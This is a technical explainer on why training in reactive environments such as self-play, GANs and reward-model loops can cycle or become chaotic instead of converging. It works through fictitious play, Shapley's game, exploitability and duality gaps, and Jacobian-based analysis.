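# Diagnosing persistent cycles in training when the environment reacts to the learner

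## What can happen when the training target moves

Training a machine-learning model usually means adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce a number called the loss. The loss measures how badly the model does at its task, such as how often it mislabels photographs or how poorly it predicts the next word of a text. In the textbook case, the data stay the same throughout training, and nothing the model does affects them.

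Many learners train in a *reactive environment*, meaning one that changes in response to the learner. A game-playing program trains against a copy of itself that also improves. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while a second learns to tell real images from generated ones. A language model trains for high scores from a reward model, a network that grades its answers, and developers revise the reward model when bad answers start to score well. A recommender trains on the clicks of users whose tastes shift with what it shows them.

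Training in a reactive environment may settle, settle too slowly to finish in practice, or cycle indefinitely. These outcomes can look alike over a limited stretch of training. The difference matters for claims about the finished model, because a run that cycles never settles on one, and the model it produces depends on when training stopped.

### Why a fixed loss rules out cycles

Write w for the model's parameters and V(w) for the loss. Gradient descent moves w in the direction in which V falls fastest. With infinitely small steps this becomes a continuous motion, dw/dt = −∇V(w), and the chain rule gives the speed at which the loss changes along the way:

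dV/dt = ∇V · dw/dt = −‖∇V‖²

The right-hand side is minus a square, so the loss falls at every moment except where the gradient is zero, and there the motion stops. A run can't return to a state it has left, because the loss would have to return to its earlier value after falling the whole way. Durey (2020), in *On the existence of limit cycles*, states that no closed orbits exist, and Rauch, in *Gradient Systems*, adds that any state such a motion keeps coming close to must be a point where the gradient is zero. A quantity like V, which can only go down, is called a *potential function*. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data, so real curves jitter, but the underlying trend is still downward.

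Let a second party move and the argument breaks. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, use about the smallest example possible. One player controls a number x and has the loss xy. The other controls y and has the loss −xy. Each descends its own loss, which gives dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The first player's loss then changes at the rate

d(xy)/dt = −y² + x²

The first player's own step contributes the term −y², which is never positive, as before. The opponent's step contributes x², which is never negative. The potential-function argument accounted only for the first term.

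The time derivative of x² + y² is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the joint state moves in a circle around the origin and returns to its starting point every 2π units of time. No function of x and y can fall throughout this motion, because it would have to return to its old value after each lap. Rauch gives a test that doesn't require solving the equations. A motion dx/dt = f, dy/dt = g descends some single function exactly when ∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x. Here ∂f/∂y = −1 and ∂g/∂x = 1, so the motion fails the test.

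Some games pass the test. In a *potential game*, every player's gradient comes from the same function, as when all players share a loss, so the earlier argument applies to the whole group. Training can also converge in a game that fails the test. Adding a small damping term to each player's loss in the example gives xy + 0.005x² and −xy + 0.005y². The two sides of the test are still −1 and 1, but the distance from the origin now shrinks by about 6 percent per lap. The run converges, though it takes about eleven laps to halve its distance, and after only two laps it would be hard to distinguish from a run that never converges.

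### Where a run can end up

| Outcome | What the system does | What a training curve tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Reaches a state that the training procedure leaves unchanged | A line that levels off and stays level |
| Decaying spiral | Circles a fixed point while slowly closing in on it | Swings that shrink, sometimes by very little per lap |
| Limit cycle | Approaches a closed loop of states, then repeats it; nearby runs approach the same loop | Swings of constant height and period |
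| Recurrence | Returns arbitrarily close to earlier states again and again, without necessarily repeating exactly | Swings that neither grow nor die out, often with no clean period |
| Chaos | Stays within bounds, never repeats, and magnifies tiny differences between two starting points | Irregular swings, easy to mistake for noise |
| Drift | Moves lastingly in one direction, with no return to earlier states | A slope, or a level line if the environment moves at the same pace |

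The circles in the xy example show recurrence. They are not limit cycles, though people often use that name for any loop. Every starting point has its own circle, and a small push moves the run onto a neighbouring circle, where it stays, whereas a limit cycle would pull the run back. Recurrence and chaos can occur together.

Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, recall a classical theorem that rules out chaos for smooth continuous motion in a plane. A run that stays within bounds there ends at a fixed point, on a repeating loop, or along a chain of fixed points with paths between them. The theorem does not rule out chaos in three or more dimensions, and a neural network has millions of dimensions or more. Two-number examples like the one above can therefore show that cycles exist, but they are a poor guide to how badly training can behave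 in larger systems.

A small change in a learning parameter can also change the outcome. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated three players with twenty actions each and random payoffs that stayed fixed throughout a run. They varied how fast the players forgot past payoffs. With this parameter at 0.1, the example run settled quickly. Other runs went into a limit cycle at 0.038, chaos at 0.037, and more extreme chaos at 0.01, where the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰. Under other settings, some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so a finite stretch of a training curve may not reveal the eventual outcome.

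### Rock-paper-scissors, and how to measure what the loss hides

The right-hand column of the table has a weakness, because a "training curve" in a reactive environment is usually a score against the current opponent. Take two chess programs that train against each other. If both improve by the same amount, each still wins as often as before and the curve is flat, but it may also be flat if both are going in circles. Letcher and colleagues list this among the basic problems of gradient training in games. They point out that with no single objective, the losses don't measure progress, and that in GANs neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality.

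Game theory has better measures, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to define them. The entries below are the row player's payoffs.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. A strategy is a set of probabilities for the three moves. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. Paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The relation "beats" is therefore *intransitive*, and two players who keep switching to the best response will cycle through the three moves indefinitely.

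A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has just one, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. The payoff at equilibrium is the *value* of the game, which here is 0.

Now take a player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who knows this can work out what each reply earns:

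- rock: ½ · 0 − ¼ + ¼ = 0
- paper: ½ + ¼ · 0 − ¼ = ¼
- scissors: −½ + ¼ + ¼ · 0 = −¼

Paper is the best response and wins ¼ per round. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it, beyond the value of the game, so this player's exploitability is ¼.

The *duality gap* of a pair of strategies is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best response. If the rock-heavy player faces one who mixes evenly, the first can gain nothing and the second can gain ¼, so the gap is ¼. If the rock-heavy player faces a copy of itself, each can gain ¼, so the gap is ½. At equilibrium the gap is 0. The average payoff between the players is 0 in all three cases. Names for these quantities vary. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls the summed gains NashConv, and *The Harder Path* (2026) uses an "exploitability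 gap" that is also zero exactly at equilibrium.

In a simulation by Garrido-Merchán, a population's payoff stays constant while its strategy keeps cycling. A single population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, and each move's share grows when that move earns more than average. The starting shares are 0.40 rock, 0.35 paper and 0.25 scissors. Because the game is symmetric, the population's payoff against itself is exactly zero whatever the shares are, but the shares follow a closed loop around the equilibrium. After 50,000 small steps, the share of rock was 0.419, and the product of the three shares, which the exact continuous motion conserves, had changed by about 0.015 percent. The exploitability never reaches zero. At the start, an outsider who always plays paper would win 0.15 per round.

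The problem gets worse with larger steps. Garrido-Merchán also ran two players under multiplicative weights, a standard rule that weights each move in proportion to an exponential of its past payoffs. Over 2,000 steps, the pair's distance from equilibrium (a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences) rose from 0.036 to 1.202. A plot of wins against the current opponent would stay flat during this run, while exploitability would rise.

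The better measure requires computing a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, that takes three sums. For a large network, it means training a new opponent, and if that opponent falls short of the best response, the model will look harder to exploit than it is.

### The last iterate and the time average

Suppose a run cycles through pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors, spending equal time on each. Every *checkpoint* (saved copy of the model) has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. But the average of the three strategies, which gives each move a probability of one third, is the equilibrium and has an exploitability of 0.

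This is why anyone claiming convergence has to specify what converges. It could be the *last iterate*, which is the model at the end of training, or the *time average*, which is the average of strategies or parameters over training. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in matching pennies, a two-move relative of rock-paper-scissors, with players who always best-respond to the opponent's past frequencies. After 20,000 steps, each player had chosen heads 50.25 percent of the time, very near the equilibrium of one half, but the strategy at any given step was still a single predictable move.

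*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, for many standard learning rules, including multiplicative weights, the time average of play converges to equilibrium while the play itself, from almost every starting point, repeatedly returns close to where it began. The theorem applies in continuous time to two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move. The proof tracks the differences between the moves' running scores. The motion of these differences preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can never shrink to a single point, and a conserved quantity keeps the cloud from escaping to infinity. Together, these two properties force the play to recur. Each player's regret, the amount by which the best single move in hindsight would have done better, still falls towards zero on average, so low regret is no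 evidence that a run has settled. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) points out that finite steps only approximate the continuous motion and break the conservation law.

In small games, one can simply use the average strategy. With neural networks, averaging the parameters of many checkpoints does not generally produce a network that plays their average strategy. To play that strategy, one has to pick a checkpoint at random for each game or train another network to imitate the whole history of play. Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret brings the average of joint play only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. In Shapley's game, a small non-zero-sum example, the average strategies of best-responding players keep cycling too. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement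 learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaotic learning in which the players do worse than at equilibrium even on average over time.

Researchers have accordingly turned to the last iterate. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces this shift for zero-sum games, where several methods now achieve last-iterate convergence. But in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that for some games, no deterministic learning process that stays put at Nash equilibria converges to them from every starting point. This result is not a reason to give up on a particular run. The game in the proof is highly degenerate, as *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) stresses, with equilibria that form a continuous ring. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct a process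 that does converge, although it has to compute an equilibrium before it starts.

Anyone who sees a fluctuating or suspiciously flat training curve needs to determine whether the run is cycling, whether a change to the training can stop the cycling, and what they can claim about the final model if nothing does.

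## Fictitious play: cycles that fade and cycles that last

George Brown proposed *fictitious play* in 1951 as a way to compute an equilibrium by repeated play. Each round, both players count how often the opponent has made each move so far and play a best response to those frequencies. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, each player in effect assumes that the other mixes its moves in the same proportions every round. The assumption is false because the other player is adapting too. This makes fictitious play about the simplest case of learning in a reactive environment, and one can follow its cycles by hand.

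### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

To choose a move, a player needs only the total that rock, paper and scissors would each have earned against the opponent's moves so far. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the sequence when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Under these rules, both players always make the same move. The table shows their first 36 rounds, with counts and totals at the end of each row.

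| Rounds | Both play | Count of rock, paper, scissors | Running total for rock, paper, scissors | Duality gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

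During a stretch of rock, paper's total rises by 1 each round, scissors' total falls by 1, and rock's doesn't change. After round 9, paper is 6 points behind rock, so it takes 7 rounds to overtake. By then scissors is 8 points behind paper, so the next stretch, of paper, lasts 9 rounds.

A *run* is a stretch of rounds in which the same move is repeated. The runs here last 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the odd numbers, so the nth run ends at round n². The cycle never stops, so the last iterate is as exploitable at round one million as at round one.

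The time average spirals in towards one third for each move, even though the last iterate cycles forever. Each run pulls the average towards its own move, but the pulls weaken because each run makes up a smaller share of the record than the one before. The hundredth run lasts 199 rounds, which is only 2 percent of the 10,000 rounds played by the time it ends. After round 36 the frequencies of the three moves are 22, 33 and 44 percent. By round 90,000 they are all within about a quarter of a percentage point of one third.

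Run lengths depend on the starting totals. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, analyse a version of the game with slightly offset starting totals, so that no ties occur. They divide play into phases, each with one run of each move, and in phase q the runs last 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds. In phase 100 the longest run is 307 rounds, out of 47,250 since the start. Here too the runs grow steadily, while each run's share of the rounds played shrinks towards zero.

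Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, under fictitious play, the duality gap of the average strategies tends to zero in every two-player zero-sum game.

### Shapley's game, where the average circles too

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found the first game in which fictitious play fails, a variation on rock-paper-scissors. In one well-known version, the winner of a round gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both players get nothing for a draw. The only equilibrium is again to play each move a third of the time, which earns each player 1 per round on average. The game is not zero-sum, because a draw is worse for both players than either a win or a loss.

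Suppose the row player plays rock and the column player plays scissors. Row gets 2 and can't do better. Column gets 1 and would get 2 with paper, so column switches to paper once row has played rock often enough. Row now loses, and eventually switches to scissors. Column then switches to rock, row to paper, column to scissors, and row back to rock. The players have gone through six combinations without a draw.

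The difference from ordinary rock-paper-scissors lies in how long each step takes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the successive stretches in which neither player changes move. Working out when the loser's new move overtakes the old one gives, apart from rounding,

Tₙ₊₃ = 2Tₙ₊₂ + Tₙ₊₁ + Tₙ

So the length of each stretch is twice that of the one before it, plus the lengths of the two before that. The lengths grow by a constant factor g of about 2.55, where g³ = 2g² + g + 1. Each player changes move every second stretch, so each player's runs grow by a factor of g², or about 6.5.

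Ganzfried (2022) simulated this game in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, and the factor is visible in the results. After 100,000 rounds, the column player had divided its play 72.9, 23.5 and 3.6 percent among the three moves. After 1,000,000 rounds, the split was 82.4, 15.2 and 2.4 percent, with the moves in a different order. In both cases, the middle share is about 6.5 times the smallest. The frequencies were no closer to one third each after the longer run.

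A formula in Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, covers both games. If a run begins at time t₀, when the player's average is x(t₀), then at a later time t in the same run

x(t) = (1 − t₀/t) · (current move) + (t₀/t) · x(t₀)

How far a run moves the average towards the current move depends only on the ratio of t to t₀. In the rock-paper-scissors table, the nth run lasts from (n − 1)² to n², so it moves the average about 2/n of the way, a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows. In Shapley's game, each run multiplies the elapsed time by 6.5, so it moves the average 85 percent of the way.

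The averages in Shapley's game approach a limit cycle that would be easy to miss on a training curve. Each full cycle takes about 270 times as long as the one before, so the swings look regular only on a logarithmic time axis. On an ordinary axis, most of the plot would show one long stretch that appears to have settled.

Each run's share of the average needn't be large for a cycle to last. *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) describes games in which both players cycle through a long list of moves, with run lengths that grow geometrically. The growth ratio is low enough that no single move ever has much of the probability, and the average moves gradually around a loop without ever stopping.

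A summary number can also hide the cycle. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) tracks several quantities over 10,000 rounds of Shapley's game. The sum of what the two players' best responses would earn was smooth and converged within 2,000 rounds, while the other quantities kept fluctuating with no sign of convergence.

Some starting points avoid the cycle. Ganzfried drew 100,000 random pairs of starting strategies, each counting as one round of history, and 33,403 of them ended very close to equilibrium. A small example suggests why. If both players start with a record of 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors, they both play paper, scissors and rock, in that order, forever. Every three rounds add one to each running total, which leaves the gaps between the totals unchanged, so neither player ever makes the same move twice in a row and the averages converge to one third each. A slightly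 different start gives the same sequence.

The players' average strategies are right, but their moves are correlated in the worst possible way. They move in lockstep, so every round is a draw and both earn 0 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1. Looking at each player's frequencies separately would not reveal this correlation.

### Geometric runs without a lasting gap

Geometric runs don't always keep the players away from equilibrium, as Moon (2026) shows in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. By Robinson's theorem, the averages approach the *set* of equilibria, but if that set contains more than one point, they may keep moving within it.

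In Moon's smallest example, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses among three columns. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the amount the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

Column can limit row's payoff to ¼ by always playing right. Row can guarantee ¼ with any strategy that plays top between 25 and 75 percent of the time, so all of these are equilibrium strategies. While row's average frequency of top is in that range, column plays right. Against right, top and bottom give row the same payoff, so row has no reason to switch and repeats its current move until its average leaves the range on the far side. Column then changes to a move that makes row switch.

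Moving the average from 25 to 75 percent requires a run twice as long as all the play before it. Elapsed time therefore triples with each crossing, and the average swings forever, much as in Shapley's game, but the duality gap still tends to zero. Moon proves that for a class of such games, the average never settles if it starts outside the equilibrium set, however ties are broken. Runs that grow geometrically are good evidence that an average isn't settling, but determining whether an opponent could exploit it requires computing the gap.

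### How slowly a cycle can fade

In the rock-paper-scissors table, the gap at the end of each lap is 4/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the gap. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that under fictitious play the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every two-player zero-sum game.

The conjecture was plausible. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, point out that close relatives of fictitious play achieve the conjectured rate, and that an idealised continuous-time version does better, with a gap of order 1/t. The proven bound was much weaker. For a game with m moves for one player and n for the other, Robinson's argument guarantees only a rate of t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, this does not rule out needing 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds to halve the gap.

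Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows players to break ties in any way. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. With two numbers, breaking every tie to keep the gap large gives a rate of t^(−1/2). With three, they nest long stretches of slow two-number play inside the larger game, which gives t^(−1/3). Repeating the nesting for larger n gives t^(−1/n).

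An obvious objection is that nobody breaks ties that way. Daskalakis and Pan's own simulations with random tie-breaking suggested the rate Karlin had predicted. Later work proved his rate for the same games when each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. So the slow rate seemed to require adversarial tie-breaking, and Karlin's conjecture survived in a weaker form.

Wang closed this loophole in 2025 with a game of ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the moves form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting totals. Play stays inside one copy for a while, then moves to the next. The payoffs between copies undo much of the progress the idle copies had made, so each copy resumes almost as if it had restarted. Phase k lasts a number of rounds proportional to k², so k phases take on the order of k³ rounds. The highest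 running total grows in proportion to k². In games like these, where both players make the same moves, the gap is twice the highest total divided by the number of rounds, so it shrinks like 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy and colleagues extended this in November 2026 to every exponent 1/k, for whole numbers k from 2 upwards. Their construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and adds moves in layers. At the first layer, play goes through a bundle of rock-paper-scissors phases, from q to 2q − 1. The added moves then reset the relative totals to what phase q + 1 needs, so the next bundle repeats much of the same play. Time passes, but the gap barely shrinks. Repeating this step on the enlarged game gives the next exponent. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has been checked in Lean, a proof checker.

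| k | Moves per player | Gap shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve the gap | Gap left after ten times as many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 32% |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as many | 46% |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many | 56% |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many | 75% |

In general, halving the gap takes 2ᵏ times as many rounds. At k = 8, doubling the length of a run lowers the gap by only 8 percent, which a little noise would hide. At k = 230, even a tenfold extension lowers it by less than 1 percent. Robinson's theorem guarantees convergence in all of these games, but no fixed number of rounds is enough to reveal it in every one.

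The games for large k may matter little in practice because they are so peculiar. At k = 4 the first full phase takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. With payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap is also tiny from early on, so the players would lose nothing noticeable from its slow decline. Abernethy and colleagues chose their parameters conservatively and don't claim that such extreme numbers are necessary. Wang's game is less extreme. Apart from the setup move, its payoffs are no larger than those of rock-paper-scissors, and after about a million rounds its gap is roughly 0.004, three times that of the rock-paper-scissors run in the table above.

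Karlin's rate holds for some families of games, including generalised forms of rock-paper-scissors under suitable starting conditions, but nobody has a general description of where it holds. The fixed schedule of ever smaller steps is part of the problem. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) let the algorithm choose each step to minimise the gap, subject to a small minimum step, and prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game.

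### Which cycles last

Outside zero-sum games, the question is often whether a particular cycle will persist. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) answers it for continuous-time fictitious play with any number of players.

The *preference graph* of a game has a node for each combination of moves, one per player. An arrow leads from one node to another if they differ in a single player's move and that player does at least as well at the second node. Except from unusual starting points, players in fictitious play switch moves one at a time and always along an arrow, so any repeating pattern of play must be a closed walk in the graph.

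The graph shows how Shapley's game differs from ordinary rock-paper-scissors. In Shapley's game, when one player wins, the winner has the maximum payoff and stays. The loser can gain only by switching to the move that wins, because a draw pays less than a loss. Each of the six combinations with a winner therefore has exactly one arrow out, to the next combination on the cycle. In the ordinary game, a draw pays more than a loss, so the loser also has an arrow to a draw, which leads off the cycle.

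For a cycle that does have exits, stability depends on the sizes of the payoffs, and Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test. Collect every player's running totals into one long list of numbers, w. While the players repeat a combination p, each total grows at a constant rate, and u(p) is the list of those rates. Suppose the next switch is from move a to move b. It happens when b's total catches up with a's, after a time

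τ = (wₐ − w_b) / (u_b(p) − uₐ(p))

This time is a linear function of w, so the totals at the switch, w + τ·u(p), are also linear in w. A lap is a series of such steps, and multiplying their matrices gives a single matrix M that maps the totals at the start of a lap to those at the end.

An *eigenvector* of M is a list of totals that a lap only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. The cycle is stable if M has a real eigenvalue greater than 1 that exceeds all the others in absolute value, and if play that starts from its eigenvector follows the cycle, spending a positive amount of time at each stop. Other totals near the eigenvector then align with it over successive laps. Each lap takes longer than the last by a factor equal to the eigenvalue, which is about 270 for the version of Shapley's game above. Computing this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a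 power of the size of the game and the length of the cycle.

The same test works for the *replicator dynamic*, the smooth continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, so these cycles aren't caused by best responses changing abruptly.

Four-step cycles are the shortest possible and are a special case. They involve two players with two moves each, as in matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Each lap returns the relevant totals exactly to where they started, and the relevant eigenvalue is 1. Every lap takes the same time, so each is a smaller share of elapsed time than the one before, and the time average converges to equilibrium. As in the xy example, every starting point has its own loop, so Biggar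 and Papadimitriou call such a cycle persistent but not stable. A four-step cycle persists only if its moves are exactly those used in some equilibrium.

This helps explain why fictitious play works so well in small games. When one player has only two moves, and barring coincidences in the payoffs, almost every run ends either at an equilibrium in which nobody randomises or in a four-step cycle. With three moves each, longer cycles can form, and a stable cycle of more than four steps prevents the average from settling. Play can also be less regular than a cycle, as in a three-by-three game from Wu and colleagues where the averages follow a much more complicated path than in Shapley's.

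Cycles with no exits can be assessed without computing eigenvalues. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that such a cycle is always stable if it has more than four steps. A four-step cycle with no exits also attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, although different starting points end up on different loops. The proof uses only which outcomes each player prefers, not how strongly, so moderate errors in estimating the payoffs don't affect the conclusion. The test requires a candidate cycle, and it is not known whether there is an efficient way to find a stable cycle, or even to tell that a game has one.

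### Cycles that pay better than equilibrium

James Jordan's 1993 game has three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Suppose each player gets 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. If all three show heads, only the third is dissatisfied and switches to tails. The second then no longer matches the third, so the second switches too, and then the first switches to match the second. Now all three show tails, and the third is dissatisfied again. Three more switches, made in the same order, bring everyone back to heads.

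Exactly one player is dissatisfied at each step, so there is only one arrow to follow. The cycle therefore has no exits and is stable by the theorem above. Two of the three players are satisfied at every moment, so the total payoff is 2 per round. At the game's only equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin and each player is satisfied half the time, so the total is 1.5. Shapley's game behaves similarly, because the cycle avoids draws and gives the two players a total payoff of 3 per round, compared with 2 at equilibrium.

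Biggar and Papadimitriou recall a 2011 result by Kleinberg and colleagues, who varied the payoffs in what turned out to be Jordan's game and found that the players' combined payoff can be higher in the cycle than at equilibrium by an arbitrarily large margin. In games like these, changing training to force the players to settle at equilibrium would stop the cycling but lower their combined payoff.

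## Gradient training of two opponents, and GANs

In fictitious play, a player can switch from rock to paper in a single round. A neural network changes more gradually because training moves its parameters in small steps along a gradient. In the xy example, where one player lowers xy and the other raises it, the pair circles the origin at a constant distance if the steps are infinitely small. Real training takes finite steps, which change the outcome.

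### Finite steps in the xy example

Suppose both players update at the same moment with step size h. The new values are

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx

Squaring x′ and y′ and adding the results gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²). Each step moves along a tangent to the current circle, so it ends outside that circle. With h = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and the distance doubles in about 139 steps, a little over two laps.

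A smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At h = 0.01, the distance takes about 13,900 steps, or 22 laps, to double. A run of 1,000 steps would complete about a lap and a half while the distance grew by 5 percent, so it would look much like a steady cycle.

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2019) prove in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* that simultaneous steps also diverge in the many-parameter version of this game. They add that averaging over time doesn't help, because the swings grow geometrically and the latest ones dominate the average.

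GAN developers usually update the networks in turn instead. The second player's update then uses the new x, so y′ = y + hx′. This keeps x² − hxy + y² exactly constant. For any h below 2, the run stays on an ellipse, and at h = 0.1 its distance from the origin varies by only about 5 percent. The run therefore stays bounded rather than spiraling outward as it does with simultaneous updates, but it still doesn't converge.

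The algebra above shows that simultaneous steps can't generate limit cycles in this example, although *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2025) states that they do. The ellipses from alternating steps aren't limit cycles either, because each starting point has its own ellipse.

### Reading rotation off the Jacobian

For larger systems, the standard tool is the *game vector field* v, which lists the gradient of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters. Training moves all players' parameters together in the direction −v. The *Jacobian* J is the matrix of derivatives of each entry of v with respect to each parameter. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement d changes at the rate −Jd, so the eigenvalues of J describe the motion there.

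Each eigenvalue a + bi describes a component of the motion near the fixed point that changes in size as e^(−at) and rotates at b radians per unit of time. The component shrinks toward the fixed point if the real part a is positive and grows away from it if a is negative. Some papers define v with the opposite sign, so components with negative real parts shrink instead.

In the xy game, v = (y, −x), and J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are ±i, so the flow circles the equilibrium without moving toward or away from it. When all parameters descend a single loss, J is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and the flow does not rotate around an equilibrium.

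The slightly damped version of the game from the first section has eigenvalues 0.01 ± i. A decaying spiral with eigenvalues a ± bi takes about 0.11 · b/a laps to halve its distance from the equilibrium, which gives the eleven laps found there. The larger b/a is, the longer a converging run looks like a cycle.

When both players update simultaneously with a finite step size h, each step multiplies each component of the motion by 1 − hλ, where λ = a + bi is the component's eigenvalue. The component shrinks only if h < 2a/(a² + b²). For the damped game this limit is about 0.02, so a run with h = 0.1 diverges even though the continuous motion converges. With the best fixed step size, about 0.01, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 13,900 steps.

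Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argue that much of the instability in GANs comes from such step errors rather than from the game. In their example, one player's loss is 0.05θ² − θφ and the other's is θφ. The eigenvalues are about 0.05 ± i, so the continuous motion converges. Simultaneous steps of size 0.2 diverge, increasing the distance from equilibrium about sevenfold in 200 steps. At 0.1 the run circles at a constant distance, and below 0.1 it converges. Heun's method, which averages the gradients at the current point and at a trial step, converges even at 0.2. It reduces the distance to about 14 percent of its starting value in 200 steps, but requires two gradient calculations per step.

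### Recurrence and chaos in games with finitely many moves

In the xy game, a conserved quantity keeps the continuous motion on its circle. The recurrence theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues extends this idea to a large family of learning rules known as *follow the regularized leader*. Each player keeps a list y of what each of its moves would have earned so far. It then chooses the probabilities x that maximise

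⟨y, x⟩ − h(x)

Here ⟨y, x⟩ is the total that the mix x would have earned, and h is now a strictly convex penalty that discourages extreme choices. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. The two players may use different penalties.

The theorem noted earlier assumes continuous time and a two-player zero-sum game with an *interior* equilibrium, one in which each player uses every move with positive probability. Under these conditions, play recurs from almost every starting point.

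The conserved quantity is the sum over both players of h\*(y) − ⟨y, x\*⟩, where x\* is the player's equilibrium mix and h\*(y) is the maximum of ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x) over x. Its rate of change is the sum of the players' actual payoffs minus the sum of what their equilibrium mixes would earn against the opponent's current play. The actual payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. At an interior equilibrium, each player's equilibrium mix earns the value of the game whatever the opponent does, so those terms cancel too. For the xy game with a penalty of ½x² for one player and ½y² for the other, the formula gives ½(x² + y²).

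If the game has no interior equilibrium, the quantity falls at first. The probabilities of moves that no equilibrium uses shrink towards zero while play keeps wandering among the others, so part of a system can settle while the rest keeps moving. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it.

Recurrent play can also be chaotic. Two players with three moves each have four free probabilities in total. The conserved quantity confines these probabilities to a three-dimensional surface, and three dimensions are enough for chaos. However, ordinary two-player rock-paper-scissors is not chaotic, as *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) notes, but it becomes chaotic when three populations play it in a triangle.

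In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos with just two players by changing the payoffs for a draw. In an example from *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, one player gains 0.5 from a draw and the other loses 0.5. The game is still zero-sum. Some starting points give smooth, almost repeating motion, while others give chaos. When players gradually forget old payoffs, the conserved quantity disappears, and the same paper finds limit cycles as well as chaos.

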